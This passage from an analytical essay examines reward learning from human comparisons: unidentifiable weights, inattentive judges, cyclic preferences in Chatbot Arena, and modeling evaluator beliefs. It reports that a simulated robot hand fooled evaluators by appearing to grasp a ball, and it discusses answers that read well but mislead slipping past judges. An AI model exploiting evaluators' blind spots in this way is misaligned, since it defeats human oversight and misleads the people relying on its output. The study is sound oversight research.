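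The philosopher Sheldon Chow separated two problems that both sides of the dispute tended to confuse. One is to keep the amount of information under consideration manageable, and the other is to consider the right information. Heuristics deal with the first, but so would a rule that the tea-making robot should consult only the first three sentences in its database, which might not be the relevant ones. Chow's conclusion is milder than Fodor's. He holds that people never make sure they have missed nothing relevant, and mostly don't try. They get by because their knowledge is organized so that the useful parts are easy to find, as books are in a well-arranged library. That seems plausible about people, but a learner that starts without this organization would have to acquire it.

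The bounded standard may be enough for a reward model that only has to predict a hurried judge's choices. But a model that will train another system needs the reward-relevant features, and identifying them requires something much closer to Fodor's unlimited standard. The patient on warfarin needs someone to consider the bleeding risk, even if a hurried judge could not reasonably have thought of it.

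### Weights that the labels cannot separate

Fodor's point about drawing the limit has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of comparisons. Take the judges from the earlier worked example, whose true weights for accuracy, length and citations are 2, 0 and 1. This time, the more accurate answer is always longer by the same number of units, so the labels determine only that the first two weights add up to 2. For any number $t$, the weights

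$$(2-t,\; t,\; 1)$$

predict every choice rate equally well. The truth is $t=0$. At $t=2$ the same labels come from people who care about length and not at all about accuracy.

Now someone asks for a prediction about a new kind of pair, a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one, with equal citations. The short answer leads by one unit on accuracy and trails by one on length, so the log-odds of choosing it are

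$$(2-t)-t \;=\; 2-2t.$$

| $t$ | Weights on accuracy and length | Log-odds of the short accurate answer | Predicted share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 and 2 | −2 | 12% |

The prediction changes sign at $t=1$, and a million more labels of the original kind would leave all three rows standing.

In practice, the learner's choice of row usually depends on a penalty on large weights, which developers add to keep the fitted model simple. A squared penalty on these two weights is $(2-t)^2+t^2=2+2(t-1)^2$. This is smallest at $t=1$, so the learner gives accuracy and length equal weight and scores the two new answers equally. An absolute-value penalty, often used to remove irrelevant features, is $|2-t|+|t|$, which equals 2 everywhere from $t=0$ to $t=2$. Crediting only accuracy therefore incurs the same penalty as crediting only length.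 Training without a penalty still picks a row. The two answers in each comparison differ equally on accuracy and length, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and training that starts with both weights at zero also ends at $t=1$.

Even the indifference is an accident of measurement. Suppose the unit of length was a page, and the developer switches to half-pages. An answer that was one unit longer is now two units longer, so the labels require

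$$w_{\text{acc}}+2\,w_{\text{len}}=2.$$

Weights of 0.4 and 0.8 now give the smallest squared penalty. The log-odds of the short accurate answer become $0.4-1.6=-1.2$, so the learner predicts that only 23% of judges would choose it. The absolute-value penalty, which did not favor either feature before, now puts all the weight on length, and the prediction falls to 12%. The judges and their choices have not changed. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as *DSArena* does, removes the dependence on units, but here it only restores the original tie.

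A feature that never differs within a pair, like length in the two goldfish poems, is worse off still. If the learner's prior beliefs treat the weights as independent, Bayes's rule gives

$$p(w_k\mid\text{labels})=p(w_k).$$

If a feature never varies between the options being compared, and the learner's prior treats the feature weights as independent, no number of labels will change what the learner believes about that feature's weight. A prior that links the weights would let it learn something indirectly. For example, a developer might assume that people who value citations also value direct quotations, so that evidence about citations counts as evidence about quotations. But the labels can't test that assumption if quotations never vary.

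### What more varied comparisons repair

The developer can easily separate accuracy from length by showing judges 400 pairs in which a short accurate answer competes with a long inaccurate one. If 88% choose the accurate answer, then $t$ is about 0, with a standard error of about 0.08. The precision of this estimate depends on how many pairs separate the two features. If only 100 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 do so, the standard error is about 0.15, and the other 9,900 labels can't reduce it, because they depend only on the sum of the weights. Optimists are right that this is ordinary experimental design, and nothing in Fodor's or Dreyfus's arguments rules it out. Researchers who test reward models for spurious features use much the same method.

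Learning what is relevant from comparisons is harder when the importance of one feature depends on another, as with the allergic jockey. Suppose an expert compares pairs of jockeys who are equally good, except that one of them is allergic to goldenrod. The allergy lowers the log-odds of choosing that jockey by 3 where goldenrod grows by the track, and makes no difference elsewhere. Both jockeys would ride the same track, so in a simple weighted sum the weight on goldenrod cancels out. If goldenrod grows at one track in ten, the expert picks the allergic jockey about 45% of the time overall, and the learner treats allergies as a slight disadvantage everywhere. This is wrong at every track, because the true rates are 50% without goldenrod and 5% with it.

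A learner that allows for combinations of features can get this right if the data include allergic riders at tracks with goldenrod. But thirty features that are each either present or absent make 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations overall, too many for any dataset to cover. A neural network doesn't need examples of them all, because its design and earlier training make it more likely to learn some patterns than others, which is another way of setting Fodor's limit.

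New contexts raise a similar difficulty. People may want a contract to be thorough and a condolence note to be brief, so a weight on length learned from contracts would be wrong for condolence notes. Collecting comparisons of condolence notes fixes the problem only for condolence notes. To handle a context that nobody anticipated, the learner has to assume that weights stay the same, or change in some regular way, between contexts it has seen and contexts it hasn't. That assumption is often reasonable, but labels from the old contexts support it only as far as the new context resembles them, and how closely it resembles them depends on which features are relevant.

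More data helps least with features the learner cannot access. If a judge rejects a restaurant recommendation because the restaurant closed last week, the label depends on a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the answers. A learner could see a thousand such labels and still not know which restaurant will close next.

### What a learner can still guarantee

A learner that can't identify the right weights may still be able to limit the damage. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the feedback equally well the feasible set. They observe that most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from this set and proceed as though it were the true one, with no estimate of what the mistake could cost. Their alternative is to consider each possible decision $x$, find the reward $r$ in the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$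 under which that decision would turn out worst, and choose the decision whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}(r,x).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The whole expression is the loss the learner can't rule out even when it chooses as cautiously as possible. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for a given use.

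The uninformativeness depends heavily on the task. In the example, suppose the developer knows that judges never penalize accuracy or length, so $t$ lies between 0 and 2. If the task is to predict the log-odds for the short accurate answer against the long inaccurate one, the true value could be anywhere from −2 to 2. The safest prediction is 0, which could be off by 2. If the task is to predict choices between answers where accuracy and length still move together, every $t$ gives the same prediction, so the uninformativeness is zero.

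The most useful case is choosing what to write. Leaving citations aside, a short accurate answer scores $2-t$, a long inaccurate one scores $t$, and a long accurate one scores 2 whatever $t$ is. Even without any information about which feature people care about, a system that writes the long accurate answer can't do worse than it would with either of the others. If it must choose between the other two, either choice could score 2 points less than the other, and tossing a coin lowers the worst expected loss to 1 point.

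This answers the claim that a learner must settle what is relevant before it can act, but only within limits that somebody else has set. If judges dislike length and $t$ is −1, the short accurate answer scores 3, and the "safe" long one loses a point. If $t$ has no limit, the possible loss has none either. Lazzati and Metelli assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is somewhere in the feasible set. A developer whose description of the options leaves out a feature that matters can't be sure of the second assumption. The guarantee therefore covers uncertainty about the weights of known features much better than Fodor's worry about unknown ones.

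### Preferences without the reasons behind them

Another argument for this view is that comparisons record the wrong kind of thing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe preference as a "thin" concept, because it ranks one option above another without indicating what makes it better. Concepts like honesty, humor and health are "thick", because applying one both describes a thing and evaluates it. On their account, people construct preferences from such values and from their reasons for acting, so a dataset of preferences omits the process that produced them. They argue that without the reasons, we are unlikely to predict how someone's preferences extend to new options in ways the person would endorse.

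Suppose two readers always reject flattering answers, one because the flattery is insincere and the other because it wastes time. If every flattering answer in the data is both insincere and long-winded, the two readers give identical labels, though they would disagree about a brief, insincere compliment. This has the same structure as the accuracy and length case, and an optimist can again reply by treating each value as a feature and collecting pairs of answers that tell the two apart.

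Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in treating values as features, but think it isn't enough. Whether a research paper is novel depends on what its field already knows, and whether an action is helpful depends on the goals of the person it is meant to help. Neither is a surface property like length. This is a strong objection to using a short list of measured properties, but a weaker one to using neural networks, which can compute complicated functions of a text. Novelty is still hard for a network to judge, because a paper stops being novel once others have published the idea, even though its text hasn't changed.

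They also doubt that people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this. It gives two options equal scores if people split evenly between them, and then predicts that if one option improved by half a point, people would choose it 62% of the time. People facing such a choice could be as torn after a small improvement as before. Comparisons could reveal this if someone thought to include the improved option, but a single score per option can't express it.

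To represent the reasons behind a choice, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each value that applies, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then acts on the result. A learner could try to infer the values from the choices, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that choices alone may contain too little information. Language models might supply some of the missing information, because they have learned from human text how people use words like "helpful".

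Working backwards from choices to values also requires an assumption about how the person chooses. A common model, of which Bradley-Terry is a special case, makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $e^{\beta U(c)}$, where $U(c)$ is how much the person values $c$ and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose what they value. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability unchanged. The labels therefore fit a judge who tries to pick the better answer exactly as well as they fit a judge with opposite values who tries to pick the one they value less. The second judge is implausible, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a general preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to exclude such cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would exclude them by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and thought. That is surely a better assumption,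 and it comes from prior knowledge about people.

### Whether the argument applies to a statistical learner

Fodor and Dreyfus were mainly attacking machines that reason by rules over stored sentences. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) describes the idea he opposed as a computer "programmed with rules and facts". In an essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted this logic-based tradition with a rival one that modeled the brain and relied on statistics and learning. Reward models come from the rival tradition, and much of the original argument doesn't apply to them.

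The amount of computation needed is the clearest case. A reward model has no database of beliefs to search, and it turns a whole prompt and answer into a score with a predictable amount of arithmetic. The regress is also much less of a problem, because the network needs no rule for recognizing a context before it responds to one. Training adjusts its response to the text as a whole. Dreyfus thought that people avoid the problem in a broadly similar way, by learning from experience to distinguish ever finer situations without representing what they have learned as rules. However, he thought this depended on having a body and needs.

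Critics had already found fault with the arguments as originally made. Pinker replies in *So How Does the Mind Work* that the mind can be computational without having the architecture of a Turing machine, the simple step-by-step device whose limits Fodor relied on. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) argue in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* that Fodor's central argument is self-defeating. Salay argues in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* that Dreyfus was too quick to blame internal representations. Language models that follow conversations on almost any subject are further evidence that computers can, in principle, pick out what matters, although the models learned most of that ability before being trained on comparisons.

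But the relevance problem can be stated without mentioning symbols. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context, and a neural network is a non-magical system. By Fodor's own definition, a reward model that reads only the prompt and the answer is also encapsulated. It can use only that text and what training has left in its weights, while the judge in the restaurant example could use anything they knew, including that the restaurant had closed.

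For a statistical learner, then, the difficulty is more about induction than search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this resembles a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, which Fodor's argument about his fridge also echoes. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't favor the prediction that later emeralds will be green.

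Comparison data can also fit features of this kind. Suppose developers collect labels only on questions where the judges can check the facts, and the judges always choose the accurate answer. The feature "accurate where people can check, and agreeable where they can't" fits those labels as well as accuracy does, and more labels on checkable questions would fit both equally well. The feature looks contrived to a person, but a network will learn accuracy instead only if its design and earlier training make accuracy easier to learn.

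## The view that labels record what people noticed

On the third view, a label reflects a person's considered judgment only as far as that person noticed what mattered. People can reward accuracy only where they detect it, and elsewhere they have to judge by something else. This makes a feature like "accurate where people can check, and agreeable where they can't" look less contrived.

### What experts miss

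Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task.

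Radiologists also miss things that matter to patients' health. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which 50 radiologists looked for nodules in seven chest scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass and 15 the lymph nodes, and years of experience did not predict who would notice.

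What people notice depends heavily on what they are looking for. In another study in the review, radiologists doing routine readings of MRI scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Directing attention can also make people miss other things. Surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head that contained two unexpected problems, a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve. With an ordinary display, 12 of 17 noticed at least one. With an overlay outlining the anatomy, participants steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either problem. A labeling guideline might similarly improve judgment on the criteria it lists while drawing attention away from everything else.

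Hults and colleagues warn that many of these studies don't isolate inattentional blindness. For example, radiologists know that a scan may contain incidental findings, so they may have been looking for a breast mass and missed it for some other reason. The reason for the miss matters when choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change the label.

People who say they missed something may also have taken in some information about it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with 25,000 people in total. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the last trial a red line appeared beside it. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 64% of these people correctly guessed which side the line had been on (chance would be 50%). That is a group figure, so it doesn't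 show that each person did better than chance. It still suggests that a feature can influence labels when the judges would deny having noticed it, as the assured tone did in the warfarin example.

The effect on a reward model depends on how judges who miss a flaw choose between the answers. Suppose one of two answers has a serious flaw, and 34% of judges notice it, the same rate at which the radiologists noticed the breast mass, and always reject that answer. If the other 66% split evenly, the sound answer gets 67% of the labels, so the reward model ranks the pair correctly but scores the two answers only 0.7 points apart. But if the flawed answer reads better, and 80% of those who miss the flaw prefer it, the sound answer gets only 47% of the labels, and the reward model ranks the flawed answer higher.

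### Attention as something people pay for

Rational inattention is an economic theory of what people do when they can't examine everything. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a communication channel of limited capacity. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay) applies the idea to choosing among a few options. The decision maker starts with beliefs about the options and can investigate them in any way, but the model subtracts $\lambda$ from their payoff for each unit by which the investigation reduces uncertainty, measured as entropy. This is roughly like charging a fixed fee for each yes-or-no question.

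A sensible person in this position buys only information that might change the choice. A traveler who knows that the train is at least as good as the fastest possible bus has no reason to look up the buses. For two options A and B with true values $v_A$ and $v_B$, Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy produces choices with

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{P^0_A}{P^0_B}+\frac{v_A-v_B}{\lambda},$$

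where $P^0_A$ is the probability of choosing A averaged over all the situations the person thinks possible before investigating. If the options look alike beforehand, the first term on the right is zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. This gives that model a new justification. Choices vary because people stop investigating before they are certain, even if their tastes are perfectly stable.

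If the options don't look alike beforehand, the first term acts as a default, and it can be strong. Suppose a judge expects the more polished of two answers to be better 70% of the time and worse 30% of the time, by one point either way. Let $\lambda$, the number of points deducted per unit of information, be 1, with entropy in natural logarithms. The best strategy then has a default term of about 2.6, and the judge picks the polished answer 97% of the time when it is better and 84% of the time when it is worse. A judge with no such expectation would pick the worse answer only 27% of the time. Halving $\lambda$ lowers the 84% to 30%. If $\lambda$ rises above about 1.2, the judge stops reading and picks the polished answer every time.

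The review *Rational Inattention* by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) suggests that the theory best describes repeated decisions where plenty of information is available, and fits quick one-time decisions less well. Labeling is repetitive, but the theory doesn't explain the judge in the warfarin example well, because the judge had no idea there was anything to check, rather than deciding that the bleeding risk was too unlikely to be worth checking. The entropy formula also fits some perceptual tasks badly. As Maćkowiak and colleagues point out, telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, although a single yes-or-no answer would settle either question.

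### Pairs that are close and pairs whose difference is hidden

Xing applies a formula of this kind to comparison labels, but lets both the default and the sensitivity to value vary from pair to pair:

$$\ell_{AB}=\eta_{AB}+\beta_{AB}\,(R^*_A-R^*_B).$$

Here $\ell_{AB}$ is the log-odds of choosing A over B, and $R^*$ is considered value, meaning how good an option would seem to a judge who had processed all the relevant information. The attention multiplier $\beta_{AB}$ determines how much the difference in considered value affects the choice. The default $\eta_{AB}$ covers whatever else shifts the choice, such as first impressions, format and the order of the answers. Rational inattention motivates this formula but doesn't strictly imply it. The multiplier can also stand for skill or fatigue, so the results don't depend on judges being rational about their attention.

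With the default set to zero, two quite different pairs can produce the same labels:

| Pair | Difference in considered value | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Hidden | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 55% |

The first pair is hard to judge because the answers are about equally good, and the second because judges can barely detect a large difference. With a multiplier of 1, they would choose the better answer 98% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model puts the answers in each pair 0.2 points apart, so training a system on its scores discourages the bad answer in the hidden pair almost as weakly as the worse answer in the close one. Xing argues that subtly misaligned behavior, such as an answer that reads well but misleads, is likely to be found among hidden pairs.

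A default can make this worse. In the warfarin example, suppose paracetamol is better by 4 points, the multiplier is 0.1, and the assured tone of the ibuprofen answer gives it a default advantage of 1. The log-odds of choosing paracetamol are then $0.4-1=-0.6$, so only 35% of judges choose it.

If attention is equally low everywhere and there are no defaults, the ranking doesn't change, because every score shrinks by the same factor. Defaults are harder to spot. If a familiar format adds the same bonus to an answer in every comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can include the bonus in the answer's score and predict every choice rate perfectly. But it will rank a worse answer above a better one whenever the worse answer's bonus is larger than the difference in value that judges detect. The model can therefore fit the labels perfectly and still learn a reward that people would reject on reflection.

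### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

When attention varies between pairs, the fitted ranking can be wrong even without any defaults. Xing's example has three options, A, B and C, with considered values of 2, 1 and 0. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the pairs look like this:

| Pair | Difference in considered value | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Share choosing the first option if $\varepsilon=0.4$ |
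|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | $\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon$ | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | 88% |

Most judges choose the better option in every pair. But a single score for each option would require A's lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is $6\varepsilon$, and the observed lead is only $\varepsilon$. Another way to check this is to add up the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A:

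$$\varepsilon+5\varepsilon-\varepsilon=5\varepsilon.$$

Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the sum around every such loop is zero.

A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model anyway gets a compromise. For small log-odds, maximum likelihood is approximately a least-squares fit. If all three pairs are equally common and C's score is fixed at 0, the fit minimizes

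$$(r_A-r_B-\varepsilon)^2+(r_A-\varepsilon)^2+(r_B-5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon$ and $2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon$. The solution is

$$r_A=\tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon,\qquad r_B=\tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon,$$

so the reward model ranks B above A. The large majority for B over C raises B's score, and the small majority for A over C holds A's score down. Together they outweigh the direct comparison of A with B. The approximation isn't to blame. Solving the exact equations at $\varepsilon=0.4$ gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. The model then predicts that 47% of judges will choose A over B, when 60% actually do.

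The ranking also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. In the least-squares version, A ranks first if the pair A and B appears more than twice as often as each of the others. Two developers with the same judges could therefore train systems that produce different answers, only because they sampled the pairs differently.

A learner that recorded the majority choice for each pair would get this example right, and some training methods learn choice rates without assuming a single score. Xing replies that these methods recover what judges choose, which may differ from what they would value on reflection. If the default is strong enough, as in the warfarin example, the majority choice is wrong.

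### Why more labels do not separate the three causes

Suppose 73% of judges choose A over B, so the log-odds are 1. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | A's lead in considered value | Attention multiplier | Default for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better, and judges see it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A is far better, but judges barely see it | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
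| B is far better, but A makes a better first impression | −4 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

More labels would measure the 73% more precisely without favoring any row. Xing's proof of the general result is short. Take any considered values and any nonnegative multipliers, and set the default for each pair to

$$\eta_{AB}=\ell_{AB}-\beta_{AB}\,(R^*_A-R^*_B).$$

These defaults reproduce every choice rate exactly, so a larger network can't resolve the ambiguity. A Bayesian prior can favor one explanation only by assuming something that the labels don't test. If the developer can rule out defaults, the majority choice in each pair indicates which option is better, but not by how much.

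The full theory of rational inattention allows fewer defaults than Xing's formula does. As *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) explains, the average of a person's choice probabilities over the situations they think possible must equal the probability built into the default. In the earlier example, the judge chose the polished answer 97% of the time in the 70% of cases where it was better, and 84% of the time in the other 30%. The average is 93%, which is the rate that a default of 2.6 produces when the answers are equally good. A developer who trusted the theory and knew what judges expected beforehand could use this condition to reject some explanations. Xing drops this condition so that defaults can also cover the effects of order and format.

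Another approach is to change how much attention people pay. Suppose judges see the same pair again with enough extra time to double the multiplier, while the default stays the same. Under the first explanation in the table, the log-odds rise from 1 to 2 and A's share grows from 73% to 88%. Under the third, they fall from 1 to 0 and A's share drops to 50%. The direction of the change would show which answer is really better. Extra time wouldn't help a judge who lacks the necessary knowledge, since someone who doesn't know about warfarin won't learn about it by looking at the word "ibuprofen" for longer. Xing recommends experiments on evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance, and also recommends collecting other measurements such as response times.

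Inattention is expensive even when there is no default and the developer knows the multiplier. Suppose the developer wants to know which of two answers is better, given that they differ by $\delta$ in considered value, and will accept an error rate of at most $\alpha$. Xing proves that the number of labels $n$ must satisfy

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta\delta\,\tanh(\beta\delta/2)}.$$

For a difference of 1 and an error rate of 5%, this gives a lower limit of 4 labels when the multiplier is 1, about 325 when it is 0.1, and about 32,400 when it is 0.01. Going with the majority, which is the best available test, takes 11 labels when the multiplier is 1 and about 1,100 when it is 0.1. Cutting attention to a tenth therefore raises the number of labels needed roughly a hundredfold. If judges could raise the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 by spending five times as long on each pair, asking them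 to slow down would greatly reduce the total time they spend judging.

### Looking for cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing tested for the loops described above in public data from Chatbot Arena, treating each AI model as an option and each vote as a label. The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split the observed log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that no set of scores can reproduce.

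The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. Random variation in the votes would create some cycles anyway, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley-Terry model was exactly true. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% ($p=0.008$). This is good evidence that no single score per model fits these votes exactly, though the evidence is weaker ($p=0.06$) if each tie counts as half a win for both models. The misfit is also small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

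Xing cautions that the result doesn't show that limited attention caused the cycles. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can create cycles without it. For example, voters might have compared one pair of models mostly on coding and another mostly on poetry. The platform also chose which models to pair. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1% compared with the 4.5% expected from noise, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own. Mathematical prompts had no excess. Xing considers this pattern suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, but mathematical answers can be just as laborious to check.

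A complete absence of cycles would not have shown that voters were attentive either. Uniformly low attention produces no cycles, and a default that works like a bonus for each option, such as a liking for a familiar format, doesn't produce them either. The test therefore can't detect the defaults that a Bradley-Terry model absorbs most easily.

### Modeling what the evaluator believes

If judges reward what they think they saw, a learner could try to work out what that was. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the mathematics for this. They start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding it.

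Suppose an evaluator prefers such a clip to one in which the hand is clearly nowhere near the ball. Neither clip contains a grasp, so a learner that treats the feedback as a response to what actually happened will infer that people like to see a hand between the camera and the ball. If the learner instead accounts for the evaluator's belief that there was a grasp, it will correctly infer that people like grasping and can then reward real grasps.

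In Lang and Forré's model, the true value of a behavior is a weighted sum of its features, $\sum_k w_k\phi_k$. The feedback instead follows

$$\sum_k w_k\,\hat{\phi}_k,$$

where $\hat{\phi}_k$ is how much of feature $k$ the evaluator believes is there. If the learner knows these beliefs, it can solve for the weights and apply them to the real features. The solution is unambiguous when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough, across everything they see, to cover the combinations of features that can really occur.

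This means evaluators don't have to notice a feature every time it matters. The judge in the warfarin example believed both painkillers were safe, so we can't infer from that comparison how much weight the judge gives safety. But suppose the same judge rejects an answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. That choice shows that the judge gives weight to safety, and a system that knows about warfarin's interactions could apply that weight to the painkillers.

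The method requires the learner to know which features the person's values depend on, what the person believed about them each time, and which features the behavior really had. It also assumes that the person weighs believed features just as they would weigh real ones. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list all the features. They prove that a more flexible model can replace the exact one if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the exact one allows, and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

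### Trusting some comparisons less than others

A simpler response is to keep the labels as they are and give less weight to the doubtful ones. Most reward learning assumes the same reliability, $\beta$, for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each label. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as sticking too closely to a first estimate. The label then gets

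$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which trust falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger such biases, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. They simulated the human labels, marking the wrong answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, the language model gave the correct answer 42% of the time before any training. Training on these labels with the same $\beta$ for all cut that to under 2%, whereas setting a separate $\beta$ for each label raised it to 68%.

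A minority of correct labels can outweigh a biased majority if their $\beta$ is high enough. Suppose one correct label has a $\beta$ of 0.9 and three biased labels have 0.1 each. When the two answers have equal scores, a label's influence on training is proportional to its $\beta$. The correct label then has an influence of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the biased labels combined, so the correct answer's score rises. This works only because $\beta$ depends on which answer the person chose. An attention multiplier in Xing's sense belongs to the pair, so it would be the same for all four labels. Setting it to 0.1 would leave the wrong answer ahead and widen its lead from 1.1 points to 11, because at such low sensitivity only a large difference in scores could produce a 75% majority.

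The method therefore assumes that the language model can already tell which choices are mistaken, and its results varied with how well the model could do so. For the 21 kinds of bias that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The method also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the model's verdicts where they were systematically backwards. If a judge chooses badly out of ignorance, as in the warfarin example, a check for cognitive bias may not detect the mistake.

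Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which of people's choices to discount. They respond that they discount choices only for biases that psychologists have documented over many years of experiments. That is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, but less so for the goldfish poems. If a reader's preference for rhymed couplets is discounted on the grounds that rhyme is superficially appealing, this might correct a lapse of attention or override the reader's taste, and the label would be the same either way.

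## The view that whatever goes unmentioned should be left as it is

Suppose people compare video clips of a household robot crossing a room, and a vase on the floor is intact in every clip. Their comparisons then contain no information about the vase. On this view, the robot should still protect the vase, because whatever an instruction or reward leaves out should stay as it is unless there is a reason to change it.

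### From facts to values

This default is modeled on the law of inertia, which *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states as "Generally, things remain as they were". Unlike that law, which is about facts, the default is about values, so it applies even when the robot can predict exactly what will happen, such as that its shortest path will break a vase.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw an explicit analogy with the frame problem in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). Like a designer working in logic, the designer of a reward has to cover what must stay the same, which includes anything the robot must not disturb during its task. They call these easily forgotten conditions frame properties. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way.

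Leaving something out of a reward function does more harm than leaving a frame axiom out of a logical theory. Without the axiom, a reasoner only fails to conclude that something stays unchanged. But when the reward is a weighted sum of features, leaving out a vase gives it a weight of zero, so the robot will break it to save a single step.

### Preferences with all else equal

One way to avoid this is to read Alice's request more narrowly, as a preference that holds when all else is equal. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright analyzed preferences this way in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). On his account, someone who prefers p to q would rather end up with p and not q than with q and not p, if nothing else differs.

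Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, gave the goals of AI planning programs a similar definition. Describe each outcome by whether it satisfies a condition $\gamma$ and by everything else about it, $b$. Then $\gamma$ is a goal if

$$(\gamma,\,b)\;\succeq\;(\neg\gamma,\,b)$$

for every $b$ that can occur both with $\gamma$ and without it, where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". If being at the door is a goal, then being there with the vase intact is at least as good as being elsewhere with the vase intact. Nothing follows about being at the door with a broken vase compared with being elsewhere with an intact one, because those outcomes differ in $b$. On this reading, Alice's request neither permits the robot to break the vase nor forbids it. The fourth view needs a further rule, that the robot should be cautious wherever the request doesn't settle the matter.

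The definition also depends on how someone describes "everything else". Wellman and Doyle's example, slightly simplified here, is a person who likes to wear a raincoat in the rain and dislikes wearing one otherwise. If the description consists of "wearing a coat" and "out in the rain", neither wearing a coat nor going without one is a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. But the following three properties also distinguish all four outcomes:

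| Outcome | Wearing a coat | Wearing a coat and not in the rain | No coat and not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, in the rain | Yes | No | No |
| No coat, in the rain | No | No | No |
| Coat, not in the rain | Yes | Yes | No |
| No coat, not in the rain | No | No | Yes |

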